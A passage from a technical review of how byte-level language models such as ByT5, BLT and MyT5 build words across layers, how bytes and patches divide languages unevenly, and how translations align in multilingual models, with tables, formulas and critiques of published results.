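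ByT5 is multilingual, but the evidence about its layers is less direct. Xue and colleagues gave it a deep encoder because this worked best, and they tested the choice by training versions with other ratios of encoder to decoder layers. To separate depth from width, they made the layers of these versions as wide as those of mT5-Large. The results below also include an mT5 with a deep encoder and CharT5, a comparison model that reads whole characters. XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the models here learned this task only from English examples. TyDiQA tests question answering in several languages, and XSum tests summarization in English.

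| Model | Encoder + decoder layers | Parameters | XNLI | TyDiQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5, narrower layers | 36 + 12 | 668M | 78.3 | 87.8 | 12.3 |
| ByT5, narrower layers | 24 + 24 | 718M | 75.4 | 83.0 | 7.1 |
| ByT5, narrower layers | 12 + 36 | 768M | 73.5 | 83.1 | 8.3 |
| mT5-Large | 24 + 24 | 1.23B | 81.1 | 85.3 | 10.1 |
| mT5, deep encoder | 36 + 12 | 1.18B | 81.5 | 87.1 | 10.8 |
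| ByT5-Large | 36 + 12 | 1.23B | 79.7 | 87.7 | 11.5 |
| CharT5 | 36 + 12 | 1.23B | 79.0 | 87.6 | 11.2 |

Moving twelve layers from the decoder to the encoder improved ByT5 by 2.9, 4.8 and 5.2 points on the three tasks, but mT5 by only 0.4, 1.8 and 0.7. Based on this difference, Xue and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns a "soft lexicon", which could cover millions of links between spellings and meanings. Spelling is a poor guide to meaning, so the model has to learn and store these links more or less one by one.

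The comparison with mT5 makes this explanation plausible, since a deep encoder would otherwise help both models about equally. But the results for the shallowest encoder don't fit it very well. If the main problem were a lack of layers for building words, the version with 12 encoder layers should do clearly worse than the one with 24. It did on XNLI, but its TyDiQA score was almost the same and its XSum score was higher. Each version also has a different decoder, and Xue and colleagues think ByT5 may not need a deep one because it runs the decoder so often. The ablation shows that ByT5 benefits from encoder depth, but not how many of the 36 encoder layers are building words.

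CharT5 reads पानी as four characters, so it doesn't have to work out which groups of three bytes form a character, but it still has to build the word. It scored between 0.1 and 0.7 points below ByT5-Large, whose layers are slightly wider. Having to combine bytes into characters therefore can't lower ByT5's scores much on average, though it could still lower them in Hindi or Thai. CharT5 exists only with the deep encoder. A version with 24 encoder layers would show whether a character vocabulary reduces the need for depth.

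Translation also provides some evidence. *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?* (2023) used gradients to estimate how much each byte that ByT5 writes depends on the source sentence and how much on the translation so far. A model that translates word by word should rely on the source most at the start of each word, when it chooses the word, and less as it completes the spelling. The study supports the idea that ByT5 works this way, at least partly. However, this evidence is about when the model uses information as it writes, so it doesn't show at which layer a word forms.

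### What the vocabulary supplies

Another approach is to give a byte-level model one benefit of subwords at a time and see which ones help. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) did this in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, using a 32-layer model of 1.7 billion parameters that processes every byte in every layer. They measured bits per byte on new text. In most tests, they provided the benefit only for the first 50,000 of 100,000 training steps, then returned to ordinary training to see whether the advantage lasted.

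If byte-level models suffer mainly because they have no table of words, a larger input table should help a lot. Gigant and colleagues added n-gram tables with about 71 million parameters, roughly the size of an embedding table for 35,000 tokens, and found only a small improvement. But their tables cover sequences of at most three bytes, so a word like "water" has no entry, and the model still had to build nearly every word in its layers. BLT uses longer n-grams, which are closer to a substitute for a vocabulary.

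Marking where subwords begin helped much more. These start marks reveal nothing about bytes the model has not yet read, and models trained with them kept an advantage when tested without them. Marking where subwords end lowered the loss even more while the marks were present, but end marks partly reveal the next byte, since a space can only follow the end of a subword. Models trained with end marks had no advantage once the marks were removed. The lasting benefit of start marks suggests that a byte-level model has to learn to find these units, and that marking where they begin helps it do so.

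The other large gain came from letting the model train on four times as much text for the same computation, which has nothing to do with words. Numbering positions by subword instead of by byte helped while it was in use but had little effect afterward. Weighting the loss by subword changed almost nothing, and training the model to predict whole subwords made it worse. Gigant and colleagues trained almost entirely on English, where subwords tend to match meaningful parts of words, and they caution that boundaries may help less in languages with a different word structure. In Arabic, even a balanced tokenizer cuts words into mostly meaningless fragments, so marking those cuts could do harm.

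In Wang and colleagues' scaling experiments, the byte-level models' lead over subword models of equal size also appeared on 21 text benchmarks. Byte-level models with three billion parameters averaged 58.6, and subword models of the same size averaged 56.8. With equal computation, however, the subword models predicted text better at every budget tested. The best byte-level model for a given compute budget was smaller than the best subword model and trained on about 3.2 times as much text per parameter.

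The byte-level models' advantage at equal size comes partly from two additions that the standard subword models lacked. Wang and colleagues gave the byte-level models n-gram tables, which the parameter counts leave out, and merged bytes into groups of four for the first 30 per cent of training so that the models got through more text. Both additions also improved subword models, but by less. The result at equal computation is consistent with byte-level models needing extra computation to build words, but they also need extra computation to predict every byte separately, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

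### Grammar in ByT5 and mT5

Dang and colleagues ran the only study that compares the layers of a multilingual byte-level model with those of a subword model. Their grammar probes for mT5-Base and ByT5-Base covered 17 languages and 43 tasks, each with 2,000 words for training and 200 for testing. In the last layer, the probes were right 82.57 per cent of the time for mT5 and 82.86 per cent for ByT5. The figure for fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, was 77.52 per cent.

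The two models reached this level differently. In mT5, the embeddings already contained much of the grammatical information, and accuracy rose only moderately in later layers. In ByT5, accuracy started lower and rose sharply after the embeddings. It then improved little with depth in English, Dutch, Spanish, Portuguese, Basque and Hebrew, while in the other languages it peaked in the middle layers and then fell slightly. Dang and colleagues conclude that ByT5 learns morphology later and needs more layers to match mT5.

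The length of the delay is hard to say because Dang and colleagues describe the curves without giving a layer for each language. A gap at the embeddings is unavoidable because the probe uses the last unit of each word, which may be the whole word in mT5 but is a single byte in ByT5. One layer of attention is enough to give that byte access to the others, and Dang and colleagues identify the jump between the embeddings and the first layer as the main difference. The delay could therefore be as short as one or two layers. Expressing depth as a share of the network would not resolve this either, since ByT5-Base's encoder is 1.5 times as deep as mT5-Base's.

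A probe for grammar can also succeed before the model has built the word. Recognising "rivers" as a plural may require little more than the final "s" and the letters just before it, while representing the concept of a river requires the other letters too. Dang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about how quickly ByT5 combines neighbouring bytes than about how quickly it represents meanings.

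The scores by language look dramatic at first. In Hindi, ByT5 averaged 87.5 and mT5 only 67.8, while in Turkish mT5 was ahead by 94.8 to 83.7. The individual tasks explain where these differences come from:

| Language | Task | mT5 | ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Case | 13.0 | 81.6 |
| Hindi | Gender | 95.5 | 90.7 |
| Hindi | Number | 95.0 | 91.0 |
| Turkish | Case | 95.6 | 72.9 |
| Turkish | Number | 94.0 | 89.3 |
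| Arabic | Case | 66.2 | 49.3 |

(The published task scores for ByT5 don't average exactly to its published language scores.)

ByT5 leads in Hindi only because of the case task, as mT5 was ahead on the other two. The Hindi case task has only two possible answers, so mT5's score of 13 per cent is far worse than guessing. This looks more like a fault in that probe than a lack of knowledge in mT5. In Russian, mT5 scored 8.5 per cent on gender and ByT5 scored 9.6 per cent on tense, which is also far worse than guessing among the three possible answers in each task. Without these three tasks, mT5 would average about 85.9 and ByT5 about 84.1, which reverses their order. Dang and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

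The Turkish result is more believable because mT5 was ahead on both tasks. Turkish builds long words by adding one ending after another, and its case task has seven possible answers, so a model may need to analyse several endings to choose correctly. Arabic had only one task, and both models did badly on it, so drawing any conclusion about Arabic would be unwise.

### Whether the depth differs by language

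Byte-level models very probably build words in their layers. The evidence in English comes from the models' internals, and the benefit ByT5 gets from a deep encoder also supports this conclusion. There is much less evidence about differences between languages, because none of these experiments measured the layer at which a word's meaning forms for two languages in the same byte-level model.

The limited evidence available gives little support to the idea that the number of bytes is decisive. Most Turkish letters take one byte, yet ByT5 did worse than mT5 on Turkish. Hindi characters take three bytes each, and ByT5 still scored above 90 per cent on two of the three tasks. Busigin and Pinter's results for rotary models also suggest that additional pieces do little harm once a word has more than a few. These comparisons are all indirect, but if they hold for meanings too, the structure of words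 may matter more than the number of bytes they take.

The amount of training is the other likely cause. Dang and colleagues found that mT5 had higher probing accuracy in languages with a larger share of the training data, especially if their word forms are irregular. Harrasse and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) improved word assembly in Arabic and German but increased fragmentation in Chinese, where they suspect the model relied more on memorisation. Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so word assembly in a language can improve or worsen even when its words are split the same way. A byte-level model could therefore build Hindi words later than English ones just because it was trained on less Hindi.

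Researchers could investigate this by running Choe and colleagues' test on ByT5 with the same word pairs translated into several languages, and recording the layer at which agreement with human ratings stops improving. Choosing words that are about equally frequent in the training text would reduce the effect of unequal training. If Hindi and Turkish words still took more layers than English ones, comparing long and short words within each language would help show whether the number of bytes or the structure of the words was responsible.

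## Whether bytes and patches divide languages evenly

A model without a vocabulary still receives more units for the same content in some languages than in others. The difference can come from the bytes or from the rule that groups them into patches. A model may also predict some languages better than others even if it divides them evenly.

### The byte premium

Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measured how many bytes languages need to express the same content. They split the byte premium of a language $A$ into three factors:

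$$BP_A=\frac{\text{Bytes}_A}{\text{Bytes}_{En}}=\frac{\text{Bytes}_A}{\text{Chars}_A}\cdot\frac{\text{Chars}_A}{\text{Chars}_{En}}\cdot\frac{\text{Chars}_{En}}{\text{Bytes}_{En}}.$$

The first factor is the length of the codes and the second is the number of characters the language needs. The third is close to 1, because English uses about one byte per character. These values come from NLLB, a large collection of translated sentence pairs:

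| Language | Usual bytes per letter or character | Byte premium |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 1 | 1.04 |
| German | 1 | 1.05 |
| Korean | 3 | 1.29 |
| Japanese | 3 | 1.32 |
| Arabic | 2 | 1.47 |
| Russian | 2 | 1.82 |
| Hindi | 3 | 2.37 |
| Telugu | 3 | 2.62 |
| Georgian | 3 | 4.34 |
| Burmese | 3 | 5.10 |

Japanese characters take more bytes each than Russian ones, but Japanese has a lower byte premium because it needs far fewer characters. The Hindi word पानी ("water") takes twelve bytes and the English word takes five, a ratio of 2.4, which is typical of Hindi.

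The highest values are less certain than the rest. Limisiewicz and colleagues found a maximum ratio of about 3.5 on the smaller FLORES-200 collection, in a group of languages that includes Burmese. Irish also has a premium of 1.97 in the NLLB list, higher than Russian's, although Irish uses the Latin alphabet. Loosely matched sentence pairs are a more likely cause than anything about Irish. Overall, premiums from the two collections have a correlation of 0.92.

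The premium also distorts comparisons of training data. Arnett and colleagues estimate that a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* makes the same point about fixed training budgets.

But much of the extra length is predictable. When Arnett and colleagues compressed the texts with gzip, a standard program that shortens repetitive data, a premium of 4.0 shrank to about 1.7. A model that uses little computation on predictable bytes could avoid much of the disadvantage.

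### Fixed patches and patches at spaces

Grouping bytes can reduce the differences between languages or make them worse. This is how two simple rules treat the word for "water":

| Language | Word | UTF-8 bytes | Patches of four bytes | Patches under the space rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | water | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Russian | вода | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Arabic | ماء | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Hindi | पानी | 12 | 3 | 4 |
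| Chinese | 水 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The four-byte column assumes the word starts at the beginning of a patch. The last patch may also contain bytes from the text after the word.

With four-byte patches, पानी takes only one more patch than "water", but some of the patch edges split its characters. The first patch contains प and one byte of the vowel sign ा. The second contains the other two bytes of ा and two bytes of न, and the third contains the last byte of न and all of ी. In an unbroken run of Devanagari, two out of three edges split a character. In Russian, whether the edges split letters depends on where the word starts. If вода starts at the beginning of a patch, the edges fall between letters, but if it starts one byte later, every edge inside it splits a letter. Since each space is a single byte, Russian text alternates between these two cases from one word to the next.

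Slagle (2024), in *SpaceByte*, proposed cutting at word boundaries instead. The rule needs a definition that works on bytes, so it calls a byte "space-like" if it is not a Latin letter, a digit or a continuation byte (any byte of a multi-byte character after the first). A patch ends after each space-like byte, unless the byte before it is also space-like. In English this means that "water" and the space after it form one patch. (One sentence of the paper calls continuation bytes space-like, but the definition and the published code do the opposite.)

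The first byte of every Devanagari character is neither a Latin letter, nor a digit, nor a continuation byte, so it counts as space-like. If there is a space on each side of पानी, the cuts fall as follows:

| Patch | Contents | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of प, first byte of ा | 4 |
| 2 | rest of ा, first byte of न | 3 |
| 3 | rest of न, first byte of ी | 3 |
| 4 | rest of ी, the space | 3 |

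The first byte of प follows a space, so it doesn't end a patch. After that, the rule makes one patch per character, shifted by one byte. It does the same in Cyrillic, Arabic and Chinese. An accented letter also splits a word, so "café" becomes two patches.

English patches averaged about six bytes in Slagle's experiments on books. Under the same rule, Russian patches would average just over two bytes and Hindi patches just over three. After accounting for the byte premiums, a Russian sentence would have roughly five times as many patches as its English translation, and a Hindi sentence roughly four times as many. The rule therefore makes the inequality considerably worse than it is in raw bytes, and slightly more so for Russian, whose characters take fewer bytes than Hindi's.

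The loss of word boundaries probably matters too. On English books, Slagle's model reached 1.009 bits per byte with the space rule and 1.112 with fixed patches of six bytes (lower is better), so placing patch edges between words accounted for much of the benefit. Most other scripts would not get this benefit. Slagle tested the model in detail only on English text, scientific papers and code, and in preliminary experiments on Chinese it did worse than a subword model. Hwang and colleagues report that H-Net, which learns its own boundaries, improved on its baselines by more in Chinese than in English.

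### Entropy patches and learned patches

BLT's entropy rule relies on a small model that Pagnoni and colleagues trained on BLT's own data. If that data contained little Hindi, the model could still predict some bytes of a Hindi word much better than others. The word पानी, for example, is E0 A4 AA, E0 A4 BE, E0 A4 A8, E0 A5 80 in hexadecimal. The first byte of a character in a Hindi word is almost always E0, and the second is A4 or A5, so even a poorly trained model can predict them. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the third byte, which has 64 possible values.

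If the small model gave all 64 possible values of a character's third byte equal probability, the entropy at that byte would be 6 bits, far above the 3.3-bit threshold for long patches in BLT-1B. A patch would then start at the third byte of every character, so पानी would again have four patches that begin inside characters. With enough Hindi in the training data, the small model could often predict the next character from the previous ones, and some of these boundaries would disappear. *KazByte* describes the rule as giving separate patches to the beginnings of words and to rare characters, and which characters are rare depends on the training text.

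The same example suggests that long character codes don't in themselves create more patches under entropy patching, because the two predictable bytes of each Hindi character don't trigger boundaries. This fits the gzip result. Entropy patching should therefore remove much of the byte premium in languages with plenty of training text, but leave languages with little text in short patches. The average of about four bytes per patch in *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) could hide large differences between languages.

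Kim measured patches by language in Bwen-8B, a byte-level conversion of Qwen3 that learned its boundaries from Qwen3's tokenizer. Patches averaged 4.9 bytes in English but 2.1 bytes across 17 languages in Brahmic scripts, the family that includes Devanagari, Thai and Burmese. A language that needs 2.5 times as many bytes as English for the same sentence would therefore have nearly six times as many patches. In Bolmo-1B, a smaller conversion of another model, Odia patches averaged 1.08 bytes, so almost every byte was its own patch. These figures mainly show how much of a tokenizer's unfairness a byte-level model can inherit. Kim also cites Lee and colleagues (2026), who found unequal numbers of patches across Southeast Asian languages in BLT.

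*Compute Optimal Tokenization* trained models jointly on six languages with a fixed amount of computation and found that the best number of bytes per patch was higher for languages that need more bytes to express the same content. This supports Ahia and colleagues' view that patches should hold equal amounts of content, and counts against using the same number of bytes per patch for every language.

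### Shorter codes

Some remedies change the codes that represent text but not the model. Limisiewicz and colleagues built one of these, MYTE, in three steps. They first ran Morfessor, a program that finds recurring parts of words without labelled examples, separately on Wikipedia word lists in each of 99 languages. They kept 4,096 morphemes from each language so that English did not get more than Telugu.

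MYTE still uses a basic alphabet of 256 byte values, so it has to free some of them. It replaces each capital letter with a special marker and the lower-case letter, which frees 26 values. One of these serves as the marker, and most of the others begin codes for morphemes.

In the last step they sorted the morphemes into eight groups by script and ranked them within each group by how much each one helped Morfessor. The top 64 in a group received two-byte codes, the next 4,096 received three-byte codes and the rest received four-byte codes. MYTE encodes a text from left to right, replacing each morpheme it recognises with its code and leaving everything else in UTF-8. If पानी is in the inventory, its code takes two to four bytes instead of twelve.

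Limisiewicz and colleagues compared sentence lengths on FLORES-200:

| Languages | Bytes per sentence: UTF-8 | Bytes per sentence: MYTE | Ratio to English: UTF-8 | Ratio to English: MYTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 131 | 109 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Latin script, much data | 149 | 129 | 1.14 | 1.18 |
| Latin script, little data | 147 | 128 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Other scripts, much data | 212 | 141 | 1.62 | 1.29 |
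| Other scripts, little data | 305 | 145 | 2.33 | 1.33 |
| Santali, in a script MYTE did not cover | 365 | 365 | 2.80 | 3.35 |

The worst-off languages gained the most. Santali, which is written in the Ol Chiki script, shows the weakness of any fixed inventory. It was missing from the inventory, and its text stayed the same length while English became shorter, so its relative disadvantage grew. Five other missing languages that use familiar scripts did benefit, and their ratio fell from 1.50 to 1.27.

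Kim and Jung's Universal Byte-Level Encoding (UBE) is simpler and needs no analysis of words. It uses UTF-16 only for characters with long UTF-8 codes. A decoder must be able to tell which encoding each byte belongs to, so UBE uses two separate sets of 256 symbols. This makes markers unnecessary but doubles the model's basic alphabet to 512. पानी becomes eight symbols, the same number as вода, and 水 becomes two, while the English, Russian and Arabic words stay the same length.

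The method shortened inputs by 29 to 33 per cent in all 39 FLORES-200 languages in which at least half the characters take three bytes. It can save little more than a third. Hindi's premium would fall from 2.37 to about 1.6, so the method reduces the inequality but does not remove it, and it does not help Russian or Arabic.

Kim and Jung summarise the inequality with the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. Here it is 0 if every language needs the same number of units relative to English, and it rises as the ratios spread out:

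| Units | Gini coefficient on FLORES-200 |
|---|---|
| Subword tokens, 32,000 entries, 101 training languages | 0.218 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 0.208 |
| UBE symbols | 0.150 |
| MYTE codes | 0.118 |
| MYTE codes, with UBE for the remaining characters | 0.093 |

By this measure, raw bytes are barely more even than a multilingual subword vocabulary. This strongly supports the view that much of the unevenness remains in the byte encoding. However, an overall coefficient is a poor guide to the worst cases, where bytes help a great deal. Santali needed about eleven times as many subword tokens as English with Kim and Jung's standard tokenizer, but only 2.8 times as many UTF-8 bytes.

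### Fairer boundaries

Ahia and colleagues designed MAGNET to equalise the number of patches and leave the bytes as they are. A few small transformer layers first process the bytes. A boundary predictor then gives each position a probability of ending a patch, and the model averages the vectors within each patch and passes the averages to its main layers. Each group of scripts has its own predictor, so a program must first identify the script of the text.

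A term in the training loss controls how many patches each predictor makes. For a text of $N$ bytes in script $S$ that the model divides into $k$ patches, the term is

$$-\log\left[\binom{N}{k}\beta_S^{\,k}(1-\beta_S)^{N-k}\right].$$

It is smallest when $k$ is about $\beta_S N$. With $\beta_S$ at 0.2, for example, training pushes the model toward one patch per five bytes. For each group, Ahia and colleagues chose one language and set $\beta_S$ to one divided by its average number of bytes per word. This gave patches of about 5 bytes for Latin script, based on English, 10 for Cyrillic, based on Russian, and 20 for the Indic scripts, based on Telugu. "Water", вода and पानी could then each form about one patch.

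The MAGNET paper trained models on nine languages and compared them with a model that used a single boundary predictor for all scripts. That model divided English into words but Russian and Telugu into smaller pieces. MAGNET needed nearly five times fewer patches for the Indic languages and produced similar numbers of patches across all nine languages.

One-word patches don't hold quite equal content across languages, because Telugu packs more into a word than English does. If the predictors met their targets exactly, 100 bytes of English would make 20 patches. Using Arnett and colleagues' premiums, the same content would make about 18 patches in Russian but only 13 in Telugu and 12 in Hindi, which would overcorrect the original problem. Ahia and colleagues also tried a target of 13 bytes for the Indic scripts, which by the same calculation would give Telugu 20 patches, the same as English.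 The predictors meet their targets only approximately, though. In another configuration, a target of one patch per four bytes shortened Indic sequences by a factor of only about three.

Longer patches also reduced average task performance in the Indic languages by 5 per cent, while performance in Latin-script and Cyrillic languages fell little or not at all. Averaging 20 bytes into one vector may discard information that averaging five preserves.

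A predictor with a suitable target still needs enough information to place its boundaries well. Kim pointed out that in UTF-8, a predictor that looks one byte ahead can't tell a Devanagari vowel sign from a new consonant. UBE avoids this problem by storing the distinguishing byte first.

Kim tested how much this matters by training small networks to find the boundaries between written characters in the 17 Brahmic-script languages. To separate the order of the bytes from the length of the code, the comparison included a version of UBE with each pair of bytes reversed:

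| Encoding | Error when looking one symbol ahead | Error when the whole next character is visible |
|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 | 8.76% | 0.20% |
| UBE | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| UBE with the bytes reversed | 8.62% | 0.18% |

The reversed version is as short as UBE but did almost as badly as UTF-8, so the improvement comes from the order of the bytes. The improvement disappears when the predictor can look further ahead, which means a designer could solve the same problem without changing the encoding.

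Correct boundaries would matter greatly for models such as Bwen-8B, which cut inside 99 per cent of written characters that consist of several Unicode characters. Kim calculated that removing these cuts from the tokenizer's original segmentation would reduce the number of units per Unicode character in the Brahmic languages from 6.1 to 2.25 times the English figure. Kim did not train a language model with the new boundaries, so their effect on anything beyond segmentation is unknown.

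### Even predictions

A model can divide text in two languages evenly and still predict one of them much worse. A fair comparison of predictions measures the loss over the same amount of content. Suppose a model needs 100 bits to predict an English sentence of 100 bytes and 100 bits to predict its Hindi translation of 237 bytes. The model predicts both equally well, but its loss is 1.00 bits per byte in English and 0.42 in Hindi. Ordinary bits per byte therefore makes predictions look better in languages that need more bytes for the same content.

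Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this by dividing the loss in every language by the number of bytes in the English version. They trained MyT5, a version of ByT5 that reads MYTE codes, and retrained ByT5 for the same number of steps. In the smallest models, MyT5 almost closed the gap between Latin-script languages and the others. The losses were 4.6 for Latin-script languages and 18.1 for the others with ByT5, compared with 4.2 and 5.1 with MyT5.

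The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because the retrained ByT5 was hardly predicting non-Latin languages at all. Those with much data use about 1.6 bytes for each English byte, and those with little data about 2.3, so a loss of 18.1 amounts to roughly 8 to 11 bits per byte of actual text. Guessing at random among 256 values would give a loss of 8 bits. The largest ByT5 also had a higher loss than the medium-sized one, another sign that something was wrong with the baseline. The gap might have been much smaller with a better-trained ByT5. If both models trained on sequences with the same number of positions, MyT5 also trained on more text in the languages that MYTE shortens most.

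Kim and Jung found no such benefit from UBE. They trained subword models of 182 million parameters with vocabularies built from either UBE symbols or UTF-8 bytes. In the first run, UBE's losses were slightly more even across 101 languages. Over three runs, the average Gini coefficients were effectively tied, at 0.1822 with UBE and 0.1819 without. But the vocabularies had already removed most of the difference in length between the encodings, and the losses were measured in ordinary bits per byte. The result shows that shorter codes don't automatically make predictions more even, but it is weak evidence about byte-level models, where UBE shortens the input much more.

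### Even lengths and the depth of concepts

Equal sequence lengths would not guarantee that concepts form at the same depth. ByT5 did worse than mT5 on Turkish grammar, but Turkish has a byte premium of only 1.04, so long byte encodings are unlikely to be the reason.

Equalizing the number of patches across languages also makes the number of bytes per patch unequal. If MAGNET's patches met their targets, the same few local layers would have to process 20 bytes for a Telugu patch and five for an English one. If those layers didn't finish processing the Telugu bytes, the main layers would have to, and the concept would form later in Telugu even though the Telugu and English sentences had similar numbers of patches. An analysis that compared only the number of patches would miss this delay.

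Nobody appears to have tested the connection directly. The studies of MYTE, MAGNET and the two UTF-16 schemes measured lengths, boundary errors, prediction loss, speed and task scores, but none recorded the layer at which a concept becomes readable in each language.

MyT5 and the retrained ByT5 are a convenient place to start because they share an architecture and were trained for the same number of steps. Researchers could compute MEXA at every encoder layer of both models, for English paired with Hindi and with Vietnamese. MYTE shortens Vietnamese by only about 1 per cent, so if length causes the delay, Hindi alignment should move to earlier layers and Vietnamese alignment should barely move. But MYTE also gives the model meaningful units, which could produce the same result even if length didn't matter, and the weak ByT5 baseline would make any difference hard to interpret.

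A ByT5 trained on UBE symbols would be a cleaner test. Its codes for Hindi would be a third shorter, those for Russian and Arabic would stay the same length, and it would not need a learned list of morphemes. The reversed version of UBE could serve as a second control for byte order. Both models would have to train on the same text.

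## Whether translations are represented more alike in byte models

Nobody appears to have measured how similarly a multilingual byte-level model represents translations at each layer. The most direct comparison uses very small models and covers only the end of the network. Layer-by-layer measurements do exist for billion-parameter models, but those models all use subword vocabularies.

### The same sentences as tokens, bytes and pixels

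Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott (2026), in *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings*, trained small encoders on the same sentences represented as subword tokens, UTF-8 bytes and pixels (images of the text cut into strips). The sentences come from SIB-200, a collection of human translations with topic labels. Each language has 701 training and 204 test sentences. All the encoders have the same six transformer layers, which avoids the differences in depth and width that complicate comparisons of ByT5 with mT5.

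The number of positions still differs. An English sentence averages 129 bytes and its Hindi translation about 330, and a longer input could preserve more information simply because the model has more vectors to keep it in. Ziegler and colleagues therefore added a bottleneck, a step that reduces every sentence to a single vector of fixed width. A learned query $q$ scores the encoder's output $h_i$ at each position, and the scores decide how much each position contributes to the sentence vector $z$. Leaving out scaling and the division into attention heads, the calculation is

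$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,W_v h_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(q^\top W_k h_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(q^\top W_k h_j)}.$$

The width of $z$ limits what the model can keep about a sentence, whether the input is 30 image strips or 330 bytes. The experiments used fifteen widths, from 256 numbers down to one.

For the alignment test, the researchers trained each model to give translations similar vectors. Every training batch contained a set of sentences in all five languages of a group. If $c_{ij}$ is the similarity between the vectors of sentences $i$ and $j$, and $P(i)$ contains the four translations of sentence $i$, a standard form of this loss is

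$$\mathcal L_i=-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(c_{ip}/\tau)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(c_{ij}/\tau)}.$$

The loss falls as a sentence moves closer to its translations and further from everything else in the batch. The learned parameter $\tau$ controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity.

The test then took each sentence in one language and checked whether its true translation had the closest vector among the 204 test sentences in another. Random guessing would be right about 0.5 per cent of the time. MEXA is stricter, because it requires a match in both directions. These are the shares of correct matches at a width of 256, averaged over all language pairs and five training runs:

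| Languages | Tokens | Bytes | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin script: English, Spanish, Turkish, Indonesian, Swahili | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Cyrillic script: Russian, Bulgarian, Ukrainian, Serbian, Kazakh | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Five scripts: English, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Byte models scored much higher than token models when the languages shared a script, but barely higher when they didn't. Within the Latin group, narrowing the bottleneck also hurt byte models less. At a width of eight, they still scored 0.23, while token models fell to 0.04. In the two single-script groups, byte models used only 1.4 to 1.6 times as much training computation as token models, because they needed fewer passes through the data. Across five scripts, they used 4.2 times as much and scored only 0.01 higher.

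### How much the small models can show

The byte models did better with fewer parameters, 5.6 million against 13.8 million for the token models. The difference comes from the token table, which has 32,000 rows and may explain some of the token models' poor results. The training sentences of the Latin group contain roughly 154,000 tokens, or fewer than five per row on average, but about half a million bytes, or nearly 2,000 for each of the 256 byte values. When a word first appears in a test sentence, the token model therefore represents it with a vector that training has barely changed, whereas the byte model has at least been trained on all its letters.

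Ziegler and colleagues note that the small dataset contains few rare words, misspellings or specialist terms, and suggest that bytes might have a larger advantage on text with more of these. That could be true of misspellings. For ordinary words, the advantage seems at least as likely to shrink with a larger dataset, since more text would give the token table the examples it lacks.

The training objective is a more serious limit. A language model learns only to predict text, and its training doesn't mark which sentences are translations of each other. The experiment shows how easily a small network can align bytes when it is given the translations, but not whether a language model would align them on its own. The experiment also compares the vectors only after all six layers and the bottleneck, so it can't show at what depth alignment appears.

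Pretrained models that read images of text have no vocabulary either, and they do align some translations without being trained to. *PIXEL-M4*, the model in *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025), groups languages mainly by script, but for some pairs of its training languages, a sentence's translation becomes easier to find from one layer to the next. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) used a test of which of two sentences is closer to a third, and controlled for language so that the choice had to depend on meaning. Scores rose with depth and were highest in the last layer. They fell when the models were trained on more languages and scripts, and a larger model scored better in the middle layers. So a model can form shared representations without a vocabulary, and its capacity affects how early in its layers it does so. However, images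 are a poor substitute for bytes, since the table shows a large gap between the two.

### A better vocabulary in billion-parameter models

The best evidence on depth comes from the tokenizer experiments of von Rad and colleagues, who trained 23 models on one language each and 16 on English plus one of German, French, Arabic or Chinese. They trained each bilingual model on 30 billion tokens, half from each language, using a tokenizer built for 419, 20, five or two languages.

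When German had a larger share of the vocabulary, the MEXA score for English and German reached 0.90 at layer 10 instead of layer 13. The advantage was visible after two to five billion tokens and lasted to the end of training. It occurred mainly in layers 0 to 8, and alignment dropped in the last layer. Von Rad and colleagues think this helps explain why Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček (2023), who measured only the output layer, found that the division of the vocabulary had no effect on matching translations.

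The logit lens also showed that models with the five-language tokenizer settled on their final output token between 0.2 and two layers earlier than those with the 419-language tokenizer. The difference was especially large for Arabic translation. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that translations may align sooner because answers to factual questions also become readable sooner. But both changes could result from a third, such as faster assembly of tokens into words, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

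### Neurons that two languages share

Even when translations have similar vectors, a model may rely on different neurons to answer the same question in each language. To test for this, von Rad and colleagues used facts that a model knew in both languages, excluding those whose answers are spelled the same in both, such as "Paris". For each fact and language, they identified the 100 feed-forward neurons that contributed most to the answer. They switched these neurons off and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

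Let $d_{own}$ be the fall when the researchers switch off neurons they found in the same language, and $d_{cross}$ the fall with neurons they found in the other language. The causal transfer rate is

$$CTR=\frac{d_{cross}-b_{cross}}{d_{own}-b_{own}},$$

where each $b$ is the fall from switching off neurons for a different fact. This correction is essential. Neurons for the wrong fact lowered the answer's log-probability by three to seven units, while 100 random neurons lowered it by less than 0.02, so many of the selected neurons must help with factual questions in general.

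Suppose an English answer loses six units when the German neurons for the same fact are turned off, and five when the German neurons for another fact are turned off. When the English neurons are turned off instead, the losses are nine and five. The rate is then (6 − 5)/(9 − 5), or 0.25, so a quarter of the fact-specific damage carries over from German to English.

In the real experiment, the rate for French rose from 0.34 with the 419-language tokenizer to 0.56 with the two-language one. The rate for Arabic rose from 0.10 to 0.33. The rate for German rose from 0.51 to 0.61, but the damage from both sets of neurons shrank, and the rate rose only because the same-language damage shrank more. Chinese changed little. Adjusting for overall model quality left between half and two thirds of the effect on shared neurons, somewhat less than for alignment.

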